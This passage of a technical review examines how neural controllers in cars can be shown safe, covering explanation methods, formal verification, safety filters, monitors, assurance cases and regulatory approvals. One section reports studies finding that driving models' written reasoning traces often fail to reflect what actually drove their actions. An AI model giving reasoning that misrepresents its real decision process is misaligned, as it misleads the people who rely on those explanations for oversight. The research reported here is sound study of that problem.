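The 62.5 per cent figure depends on the team's strict reading of "causal", which rules out purely statistical links. The team also formulated two of the four hazard criteria itself, effect size and control for confounding, based on what it takes the standards to imply. With only the other two criteria, the paper's scores would allow a gap anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent, so hazard identification could fall below the 30 per cent threshold. The researchers, all NVIDIA employees, did the scoring themselves and propose that outside raters repeat it.

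### What the causal model missed

The scores concern only the type of output, and a causal graph can have the wrong arrows. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore tried three of the six methods on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They tested an NVIDIA driving model that plans a car's path from camera images, a very different task from controlling an engine or gearbox. They disturbed the images in seven ways: extra brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and covered sensors.

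The methods produced the expected types of output, but the causal model missed real effects. A program built the model's graph from the data, drawing an arrow only where a statistical test found a strong enough link. The graph had a path to the planned trajectory from only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise). A looser threshold added a path from fog, but blur, rain and covered sensors still had none, even though a comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances had an effect. The team attributes the missing arrows to small effects and sparse data, which the test could not handle.

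Diagnosis went no better. A program that used the later signals to identify which disturbance had caused a failure was right 30.4 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8 per cent.

SHAP was of some help in explaining silent failures, in which the model's reasoning trace stayed the same although the end of its planned path moved by more than a metre. It ranked the actual disturbance among its top five factors in 52.9 per cent of the cases examined. In one of the other cases, the car was approaching a stop signal in an artificially brightened image, and SHAP ranked the brightness eighth.

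Priyadershi and colleagues' comparison of clean and disturbed clips is a controlled experiment, though they call it correlational, because they added the disturbances themselves to the same clips. It shows whether rain alters the path, a question on which the fitted causal model gave the wrong answer, but it does not show the steps between the rain and the altered path.

### Does a reasoning trace reflect what produced the action?

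Some driving models write down a reason before they plan a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced one from NVIDIA. Its developers produced example reasons using both human and automatic labelling, trained the model to imitate them, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, the path and the agreement between the two. They expect the model's written reasons to allow safety checks while the car is driving.

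No engine controller works like this 10-billion-parameter model. In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), the model took 8 to 15 seconds per prediction on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow for a control function. The research is still relevant because it tests the most convenient kind of explanation, one that the network generates itself.

A reasoning trace can improve a model's driving without accurately describing how the model chose its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that led to the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that a coherent trace may be a rationalisation with no causal link to the final decision.

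The best evidence for traces comes from Priyadershi and Frtunikj. They disturbed the camera images in eight ways and compared the model's output before and after. The planned path moved by 4.1 metres on average when the trace stayed word for word the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so they overstate how far the car would be off at any one point. Suppressing the trace also raised the average error of the planned paths from 2.06 metres to 2.33.

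A changed trace could therefore serve as a warning. It flagged 79 per cent of the large deviations under mild noise but only 63 per cent under heavy noise, where it also gave a false alarm in 27 per cent of the harmless cases. The test also compared each disturbed image with a clean copy, which a car in real fog does not have. The researchers call the link correlational. A disturbed image could alter both the trace and the path without either affecting the other.

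Testing whether the trace affects the path requires changing only the trace. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, rewrote the trace, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let the model plan a path from the new text. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

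In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path much more than changing its meaning did. A newer version of NVIDIA's model, Alpamayo-1.5, was the most sensitive to meaning, but the strongest edit moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That distance is not negligible for a nudge within a lane, so the text seems to have some influence.

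Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited traces matched the paths. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side given in its trace in only 71 of 155 scenes. Bends in the road may account for some of the mismatches, because the check uses only the side on which the path ends. AutoVLA's path matched its trace in 66 of 74 scenes from the same data set, but most changes to the meaning of the trace hardly affected the path. AutoVLA's traces usually describe what the car will do, but they do not seem to be the main reason it does it.

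Braking shows the difference most clearly. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed stationary obstacles in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5. The car hit the obstacle in 58 per cent of its planned paths. In one test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthways to sideways. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel increased by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so they treat this result only as supporting evidence. In a separate test on real clips, swapping only the traces affected the planned distance less than any other change they tried. Removing the record of the car's recent speed affected it by far the most.

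The network could have braked for the obstacle. When the researchers fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5 per cent. They could also detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the network's internal values. This is a warning for engineers who try to explain a network by finding a meaningful quantity inside it. Such a finding shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses it.

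*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, whose traces can look faithful but leave out key factors. A car's trace may describe an obstacle accurately but omit the car's recent speed, which influenced the plan far more.

Training can make reasoning traces more consistent. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model when its description of the scene, its reasons and its action agreed. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over the existing method. They point out that the training removes some false explanations but doesn't prove the rest true, because a model can produce a consistent trace and compute the action by another route. In their check of 200 examples, reinforcement learning had often improved the path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

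### Debugging, data gaps and hypotheses

An explanation can save an engineer time even if it proves nothing. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses SHAP on a network that controls an industrial compressed-air system. Averages over many situations show which inputs matter most. Plots of each input's value against its contribution to the output show whether the network responds in a physically plausible way, and a breakdown of a single command helps with debugging and unusual cases. If a pressure sensor had no influence on a pressure controller, for example, engineers would have good reason to look for a fault.

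Explanations can also point to missing data. Priyadershi and Frtunikj concluded from the changed traces and the errors in the planned paths that their driving model needed more training with low light and heavy noise, and more examples of stop signals and of following another car. Priyadershi and colleagues also accept using SHAP to choose what to investigate, provided nobody presents its ranking as the causal evidence in the assurance case.

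A SHAP plot for the EGR valve might attribute a large reduction in recirculation to low coolant temperature. This suggests that the network has learned a cold-weather strategy, but the cause could be another input that changes as the engine warms up. To check, engineers can repeat the same drive on a hardware-in-the-loop rig at several coolant temperatures, changing nothing else, and count the cold starts in the training data. If recirculation falls at low temperatures, they can retrain the network with more cold starts or program the strategy outside it.

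## Can a neural controller be shown safe without being explained?

If a ten-line program and a neural network give the same valve command in every state the engine can reach, they are equally likely to stall the engine, because it responds to the valve's position, not the reason for it. Safety requirements reflect this, as in Salay and Czarnecki's notation, which limits the valve's opening while the car is pulling away but doesn't specify how the software chooses a command. On this view, an explanation is useful only if it tells engineers something about the commands, and they don't need one if they can establish the commands' limits directly.

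It is difficult to show that a controller is safe in every state the engine can reach, because tests cover only some of those states. A controller that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. After a million passed tests, the controller could still fail about three times per million commands, which at ten commands a second is about once every nine hours. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real driving.

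Tests also check only what somebody has thought of. Laflamme and colleagues' test drive would not have exposed a gear table that never selects first gear. Mathematical proof can deal with the untested states, but it helps less with requirements nobody wrote down. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and concluded that industry had a crucial need for more interpretable networks.

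### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis replaces individual tests with a calculation over a whole set of states. It needs a model of the plant, which is the engine or vehicle under control. The network and the plant together form the closed loop

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))),

where x(k) is the state at step k, π is the network and f is the plant model, which gives the next state. The program starts with a set X₀ that contains every permitted starting state. From this it calculates a set X₁ that contains every state that can follow, then X₂ from X₁, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no permitted start can lead to an unsafe state within the steps calculated.

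Computing the exact sets is usually intractable. The tools therefore compute larger sets that are certain to contain the exact ones, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. If a larger set overlaps the unsafe states, this does not prove that the controller is unsafe, because the vehicle may never reach the states in the overlap.

This excess can grow quickly. Suppose a car starts 40 to 60 centimetres to the right of the lane centre and must stay within 70 centimetres of it. At each step, a network returns the correction −0.5x for an offset of x, so the car moves halfway back to the centre. After five steps the true offset is less than 2 centimetres.

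A crude program bounds the offset and the correction separately. The offset lies between 40 and 60 centimetres and the correction between −30 and −20, so the program puts the next offset between 40 − 30 = 10 and 60 − 20 = 40 centimetres. The true range is only 20 to 30, because the smallest offset never occurs with the largest correction, as the program assumes it can. After five steps the program's range runs from −74 to 78 centimetres, so it can't rule out that the car has left the permitted strip.

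One remedy is to carry the formula x − 0.5x = 0.5x through the calculation, which keeps the link between offset and correction. Another is to split the starting range. If the program treats 40 to 50 and 50 to 60 centimetres separately, its range after one step shrinks to between 15 and 35. Current tools combine both ideas. They enclose the network between two linear functions,

A₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂,

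and split the set further wherever these bounds are too loose.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often badly overestimated the reachable sets. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease the problem by also calculating backwards, from a given set to the states that lead into it.

### Verified cars that crashed

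*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tried an early tool, Verisig, on a small racing car. A network steered the car through a corridor using only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

The car's LiDAR scan had 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. With 41 rays, the analysis of two of the 100 slices into which the team had cut the starting strip did not finish within a day. The network took up about a tenth of the computing time. The sensor model was much harder to analyze, because near a corner a small change in position can change which wall a ray hits, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately.

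The team then drove the real car with 12 networks that used 21 rays each. Verisig had verified seven of these networks. When most reflective surfaces in the corridor were covered, 109 of 120 runs ended without a crash, but only 76 did when the surfaces were uncovered. In the uncovered corridor, one verified network crashed in all ten of its runs and another in eight, while a network that Verisig had failed to verify crashed in only two.

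When a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, the wall seems to be missing. The proofs assumed correct distances, so they were valid for the model but not for the uncovered corridor. The two verified networks that crashed most had already needed finer slices of the starting strip than the other five, which Ivanov and colleagues regard as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. A proof about an exhaust valve would have the same limit if the model assumed a clean valve and soot had narrowed the real one.

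### What the tools can prove now

The tools have since become much faster. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly comparison, with four tools and 12 benchmark problems. One problem is a cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 units. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. CORA, one of the tools, took 3.2 seconds to prove that it does.

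The proof covers only starting speeds from 30 to 30.2 metres per second for the following car and from 32 to 32.2 for the car ahead. Covering every pair of speeds from 0 to 40 in steps of 0.2 would take 200 × 200 = 40,000 such proofs, or about 35 hours at the same rate. A carmaker could run that many, although some starting speeds would be unsafe and others would take longer to prove safe. The model also leaves out hills, wet roads and worn brakes.

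CORA failed to verify a controller that docks one spacecraft with another. Simulations looked stable, but the calculated set grew too large to be useful, as in the lane example. On a robot navigation task, the proof took 412 seconds for a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers can therefore make a network much easier to verify without making it easier to understand.

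*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a newer tool, CLIPPER. They tested it on 12 problems from the previous year's comparison, in a version that checks the state only at fixed time steps. CLIPPER certified six of the eight systems that met their requirements and calculated reachable sets for the four that did not. Its cruise-control proof took half a second, compared with 60 seconds for CORA on the same version. It could not solve the docking problem or one involving a drone with 12 state variables, and the paper still calls scalability "the central obstacle".

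The networks in these comparisons have at most a few hundred units, and a network for a valve or a gearbox need not be larger. For such a function, the plant would probably be harder to analyse than the network, because a diesel engine's gas flows, turbocharger and combustion are more complicated than two cars on a straight road.

### Correcting a dangerous command

A safety filter checks each command in operation instead of proving in advance that all of them will be safe. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software*, describe a common design. Engineers first define a margin h(x), called a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter then looks for the command u that is closest to the network's command u_N and still satisfies the barrier condition:

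minimise (u − u_N)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The condition allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant γ sets how fast.

For a car following another, the margin could be the gap in metres minus twice the car's own speed in metres per second. Suppose the gap is 60 m, the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the one ahead at 20 m/s. The margin is 60 − 50 = 10, and it changes at a rate of (20 − 25) − 2u, where u is the car's acceleration. With γ = 0.2, the condition is −5 − 2u ≥ −2, so u may be at most −1.5 m/s². If the network commands 0.5 m/s², the filter replaces it with −1.5 m/s², but it leaves a command of −2 m/s² unchanged.

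An engineer can explain every such intervention with one line of arithmetic, regardless of what is inside the network. The programmed valve limit in Picerno and colleagues' controller is a simpler filter of the same kind that uses a fixed bound. The cap on a residual network's correction is a weaker safeguard, because a small correction can still be unsafe.

The guarantee depends on the plant model in two ways. First, the car has to deliver the acceleration the filter commands. If a downhill slope reduces the braking from 1.5 to 0.9 m/s², the margin shrinks by 3.2 metres per second instead of the permitted 2. Second, a command that meets the condition has to exist. If the margin is zero and the car ahead has slowed to 10 m/s while the follower is still travelling at 25 m/s, the filter has to command braking of 7.5 m/s², which may be impossible on a wet road. Engineers have to choose the margin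 so that this can't happen, which requires knowing the braking limits of both cars. The filter also relies on correct measurements of the gap and the speeds.

A filter can make a controller perform worse because the filter picks the nearest safe command without considering later effects. In Zheng and colleagues' cruise-control simulation, adding a filter to a trained network reduced its long-term performance. When they trained the network with the filter in place, it performed about as well as model predictive control.

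Many learned engine controllers have no such filter. Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, ran a trained network on a real engine with one cylinder converted to burn hydrogen and diesel together. During training, they included large penalties in the reward for leaving a permitted range, an approach they call "soft-safety". Such penalties make violations rarer in training but don't rule them out afterwards. They also trained the network on a neural model of the engine, whose typical prediction errors reached nearly 5 per cent.

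### Monitors, fallbacks and independence

A runtime monitor can check for problems that a filter does not cover, such as a frozen sensor or an input unlike anything in the training data. When it finds one, the controller needs a fallback. An engine could switch to a conventional map, but engineers would have to calibrate and test that map too, so the network would save them less work. A steering system's fallback has to keep the car in its lane until the driver takes over, so the system can't simply switch off.

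Under ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two independent parts, such as a network and its safeguard, if each can meet the requirement alone. They may then develop one or both parts to a lower level. For example, they can split an ASIL B requirement into two ASIL A parts, or into one ASIL B part and one QM part. In the valve example, the programmed limit would be the ASIL B part and the network would be the QM part. Engineers could then show that the engine won't stall without inspecting the network's weights.

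Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, stress that this requires that no common cause can disable both parts. The valve network and the limit would fail together if both read the same speed sensor and it wrongly reported that the car was already cruising. On a shared ECU, the network's program could overwrite the limit's memory or use up its computing time. Two networks trained on the same data could both be wrong about a cold start at altitude, even on separate computers.

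A shared cause of failure can cancel most of the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose the network and its safeguard each fail once in 1,000 drives. If their failures are independent, they both fail on the same drive once in a million drives. If one network failure in ten comes from a sensor fault that also disables the safeguard, they both fail about once in 10,000 drives, a hundred times as often.

None of the 83 studies Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defending against common causes of failure. Kirchner and colleagues propose a design with separate network branches for different sensors, but it is only a concept, and they leave the proof of independence to future work. It is easier to argue that a short program with its own sensor is independent than to argue the same for a second network.

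### An electric motor without a position sensor

The most complete automotive example is *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. It describes a network that estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor, which the motor controller needs to apply current in the right direction. A sensor normally measures this angle, but the network calculates its sine and cosine from currents and voltages instead, which saves money and space. A conventional controller still computes the command.

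The team first worked out how much error the motor could tolerate. In simulation, they added errors to the angle and checked whether the motor's speed strayed by more than 2 per cent for longer than 10 milliseconds. The motor could cope with some offsets of 5 to 10 degrees, but the team chose a cautious tolerance of 3. They then required that for every disturbance m in a realistic range,

Pr(change in estimated angle ≤ 3° under disturbance m) ≥ 0.95.

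The team tested the network with seven kinds of input disturbance. It met the 95 per cent criterion for scaling errors of up to 5 per cent, random noise, short spikes, missing values and frozen values. It was weak against bias, a constant offset like that from a drifting current sensor. Delayed inputs also caused errors, though the team considers the longer delays it tested unrealistic.

Some of these passes are weaker evidence than they seem. The spikes, missing values and frozen values affected only about 1 per cent of the data, so even if the network had been wrong on every affected value, roughly 99 per cent of its estimates could still have been within 3 degrees. The criterion also ignores whether errors are scattered or consecutive. At an assumed 10,000 estimates a second, a 5 per cent error rate would mean 500 bad estimates a second. Scattered errors might do no harm, but 100 in a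 row would last 10 milliseconds, the limit the team had set for speed errors.

Engineers also had to convert the network for the motor's embedded chip, which stores numbers less precisely. Scholz and colleagues gave this step an error budget of 1 degree:

import error + rounding error + optimisation error + code error ≤ 1°.

One degree corresponds to an error of about 0.017 in the sine and cosine, and over 95 per cent of the measured errors were below 0.005. The team also set a limit of 0.005 for the mean squared error, which is too loose for the budget because its square root is 0.07, or about 4 degrees. This makes no difference here, since the measured value of 0.0000029 corresponds to only 0.1 degrees. The team assumed that the last step, generating the code, was correct, and it measured the conversion only with undisturbed inputs.

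Finally, the team tested four detectors designed to raise an alarm when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Two measure how far an input lies from the training data, one in a simplified way. The other two estimate how common similar inputs were in training. The table shows the share of inputs each detector flagged at the strongest disturbance.

| Disturbance | Desired response | Mahalanobis distance | Diagonal distance | Kernel density | Histogram |
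|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Flag | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Delay | Flag | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Random noise | Flag | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Scaling error | Ignore | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Spikes, missing or frozen values | Ignore | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

None of the four detectors met the criteria for every disturbance. The histogram detector was best at finding bias, the disturbance that the network handles badly, but it still missed a third of the affected inputs. It also flagged up to almost 90 per cent of inputs at motor loads that it should have accepted. The detectors could perform worse in a car, because the team tuned each detector's threshold separately for each disturbance, and the disturbance a car will meet isn't known in advance.

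Scholz and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not enough and recommend simpler checks alongside them. Such checks are well suited to detecting bias, for example. The three currents in an ordinary three-phase motor add up to zero, so a short program that reads all three sensors can detect an offset in one of them. They also recommend monitoring at higher levels, with a backup controller if the network fails and a vehicle-level function that switches to a safe mode when conditions fall outside those tested.

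They advise engineers to aim for "grey-box understanding", a partial insight into the network instead of a full explanation. So far the network has run only a 6,000-rpm test motor, not a car's drive motor. The team converted it for chips that Infineon sells. The case still shows how far engineers can get with tolerances, disturbances and error budgets, without referring to individual weights.

### From evidence to an assurance case

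All this evidence needs an argument that connects it to the safety requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) sets out a process called AMLAS-RL for networks trained with rewards. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument.

Engineers first derive safety requirements from the hazards and then translate them into requirements for the learned component. In the third stage, which replaces the usual data-set requirements, they show that the simulator is accurate and covers the operating conditions. They also write plans for training, testing and verification. In the fourth stage, they train the component and log the reward function and other design choices. A separate team then verifies the component using a plan that the developers have not seen. In the last stage, engineers test the component in the whole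 system and log the sequences of states that lead to errors.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The verification team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 that started close to an obstacle. It also recorded 5,000 runs to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, then analysed the model with a program.

| | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
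|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. Without using any explanation of the network, the targeted tests revealed a weakness that the developers' own 1,000 random trials had missed.

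The paper claims more than its results support. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. The second requirement is that the vehicle must not spend longer than 20 steps in an unsafe zone. The paper compares this limit with an average of 15.5 steps, which can include many missions well above 20.

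The printed formulas also contain a slip. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but the formula for the first requirement uses code 2, so it requires the vehicle to crash with a probability of at least 0.6. The reported results show that the team must have used the right codes in its calculation. Still, a verification program would have checked the wrong formula just as rigorously, and only a person who reads it and knows what the vehicle is for can notice the mistake.

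### Wrong requirements and unexplained failures

Behavioural evidence can show whether a neural controller in a car stays within a stated limit, as long as the plant model and sensors are good enough, but not whether engineers have stated the right limits. A valve network that had learned an illegal cold-weather emission strategy could pass every proof about stalling, and the filter would never intervene. An explanation such as a SHAP plot might help engineers find the missing requirement, which they could then write down and test.

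After a failure, engineers have to know the cause before they can choose a repair, even if a monitor limited the damage. Suppose an electric car jerks, and the logged estimate of the rotor angle was 8 degrees off. The engineers can run the recorded inputs through both the original network and the converted one. If only the converted network is wrong, the conversion is at fault. If both are wrong, the engineers can remove a suspected sensor offset from the inputs and try again. An error that then disappears suggests that the sensor was offset and that the network tolerates too little bias.

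This is an explanation, although it treats the network as a single part and does not involve its weights. It is enough for engineers to decide whether to replace a sensor, repeat the conversion or retrain the network. If they retrain the network, they have to repeat the disturbance tests.

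## Is opacity what keeps neural controllers out of production vehicles?

In their introduction, Kampmeier and colleagues call limited interpretability "the main problem" in turning learned powertrain strategies into production calibrations. They are engineers in the field and may well be right, but they calibrated a map in their experiment and did not test this claim. Laflamme and colleagues also make the claim as background.

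There is no known public record of a carmaker, assessor or authority rejecting a neural controller because nobody could explain it. That proves little, since carmakers rarely publish the designs they drop, and there is no record when a project leader rules out a network at the first meeting. Nobody seems to have searched for such cases systematically, either. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from what practitioners report, which networks are in use on the road, and what authorities asked for when they approved or restricted one.

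### What practitioners report

Robustness was the biggest worry in Borg and colleagues' 2017 survey, and the remedies favoured there and in the workshops do not explain the network. Survey respondents rated simulated test cases highest, with 18 of the 49 calling them extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. Workshop participants favoured a safety cage, a runtime monitor that falls back on conventional software.

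One result from the survey supports the opacity claim. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency as more important, with a correlation of 0.61. Borg and colleagues take this as a sign that non-experts find the problem of transparency hard to grasp. If so, industry may have underrated it at the time, because only a third of the respondents could build a machine-learning system, even with guidance.

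For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about AI certification and explanation methods. The paper doesn't name their industries. Several had used such methods to find errors during development, but the interviewees largely expected them to be "at most a helpful asset" for certification. They agreed almost unanimously that explainability can't really be measured, which would make it hard for a certifier to set a pass mark. They also reported that many projects leave explanation methods out, partly because the benefit seems too small to justify the cost. Those projects would probably include them if an explanation were all they needed to reach the market.

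The same interviews show how opacity can make testing less informative. One expert pointed out that ordinary testing assumes a result for one input also holds for similar inputs. A tester can rely on this within one cell of a map. It is hard to tell which inputs a network treats alike, so each test result applies to fewer inputs. Ordinary testing also assumes that a competent programmer doesn't make errors that look random, but no programmer chose the network's weights. For certification, the interviewees expected more from formal verification and from measures of a network's uncertainty than from explanations.

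Other lists of obstacles include opacity as one item among several, or leave it out.

- The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a working group covering aircraft, cars and railways, names explainability as one of seven challenges, alongside robustness, data quality and verifiability.
- Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control*, whose team included an engineer from Jaguar Land Rover, summarise the challenges as computation, choice of architecture, goal specification, generalisation, verification and safety.
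- In a 2019 survey of developers across several industries, reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), system complexity was the hardest problem and uncertain environments came second. Only 12 per cent of the cases used machine learning at all.
- Heyn et al. (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners about another gap, how to write requirements for the data and the monitors.

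All of this evidence predates ISO/PAS 8800, and none of it records a decision on whether to use a neural engine controller in a particular car.

### Networks that reached production

Neural networks have been in production cars for about two decades. The Aston Martin DB9 of 2004 reportedly used one to detect misfires, which happen when the fuel in a cylinder fails to burn. A misfire slows the crankshaft slightly, and in a twelve-cylinder engine this is hard to distinguish from other vibration. The network does not itself control the engine, but an undetected misfire can let unburnt fuel overheat the catalytic converter, and a false alarm turns on a warning lamp.

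dSPACE, which sells software for installing small neural networks on ECUs, says they are typically used today as virtual sensors. *The Benefits of TinyAI for CAM Control Systems* (Dickie, 2025) describes an example from the tool maker ETAS, in which a network uses the vehicle's speed, the position of the steering motor and two torque measurements to work out whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The steering wheel then no longer needs a touch sensor. Another network classifies the height of obstacles from the echoes of parking sensors. Networks of this kind have 1,000 to 10,000 parameters.

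ETAS makes a stronger claim in *Deploy AI models to embedded systems with high quality* (2026), a leaflet for a trade symposium in January. It says functions built with its tool are deployed in series products "widely at Bosch". ETAS belongs to Bosch and sells the tool, so this is not independent confirmation. The leaflet gives no function, vehicle or ASIL, and Bosch also makes power tools and household appliances, so the products may not all be cars. ETAS also calls the tool usable in safety-relevant projects, but Bosch or a carmaker would have to confirm whether any safety-relevant function built with it is on sale.

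The table sorts these and earlier examples by what the network delivers and what a wrong output can cause.

| Function | Network's output | Likely result of an error | Furthest stage publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfire detection | Diagnosis | False warning or damaged catalytic converter | Production, reportedly |
| Hands-on detection | Estimate | Missed or needless warning to the driver | Supplier's example, production unconfirmed |
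| Obstacle height when parking | Classification | Needless stop or low-speed bump | Supplier's example, production unconfirmed |
| Sign, lane and pedestrian recognition | Description of the surroundings | Missed or needless braking | Production |
| Rotor angle of an electric motor | Estimate inside the control loop | Wrong torque | Test motor |
| EGR valve control | Command | Stalled engine or excess emissions | Hardware-in-the-loop rig |

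Engineers can't interpret the weights of any of these networks, so opacity alone doesn't explain why some are in production vehicles and others are still in the laboratory. Most of the networks in production only output information, and other software or a person decides how to act on it. A pedestrian detector can still cause a serious accident, but carmakers have no good hand-written alternative.

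### The approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

Networks that steer and brake are now on public roads too, which seems to refute the claim that opacity keeps them out of production vehicles. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for the Netherlands, according to its Finnish counterpart, Traficom (2026). Tesla has described recent versions of the software as a network trained end to end, from camera images to driving commands. Electrek (2026), citing RDW's statement, reports that the European version differs substantially from the American one.

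RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* sets out the evidence for the approval. In an assessment lasting more than 18 months, the authority carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own and tested for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, compared cars with the system to recent Teslas without it, and had its experts review Tesla's statistics. RDW does not mention any explanation of how the network reaches its decisions. The confidential file may contain more, and UN rules require at least an outline of the function, but the published grounds for approval are tests, driving data and supervision.

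RDW's assessment relies heavily on driver supervision. RDW stresses that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It considers the system at least as safe as other driver assistance because the car continuously monitors the driver. RDW has also temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

RDW adds that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas have since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, this suggests a rate below about one incident per 8 million kilometres. That rate applies to the network and a monitored driver together. RDW does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was switched on for the whole distance.

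The public objections are mostly about the system's behaviour and missing evidence. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, asked EU countries to reject two speed-related functions. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved a cut in the car's maximum margin over the speed limit, from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. An Estonian official had also worried about speeding, but told Just Auto that Estonia approved the system because drivers remain responsible.

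In a letter to ministers, ETSC wrote that no public evidence shows the system improves safety without adding new risks, and asked for an answer from someone other than the manufacturer. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) describes how authorities have withheld the data. Tesla also pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters and reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). This secrecy is separate from the opacity of the neural network, because Tesla and RDW could publish the test results without explaining the network's weights, and the results would still be needed if the weights were explained.

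The EU as a whole has not decided whether to approve Tesla FSD. By early October, seven countries besides the Netherlands had granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Prior (2026), in *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts 12 member states in favour by late November. EU-wide approval needs 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Member states may vote on 15 December on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

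An engine controller could not rely on a supervising driver in the same way. A driver who notices the car drifting can turn the wheel, but can't see the EGR valve or close it. Engineers would need a programmed limit or a monitor instead.

### Waymo and the California freeway restriction

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the learned parts of the driving system. One model combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A second, slower model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third part uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. The full models are too large for the car, so Waymo distils them into smaller networks. The company does not state whether a network also turns the planned path into steering and brake commands.

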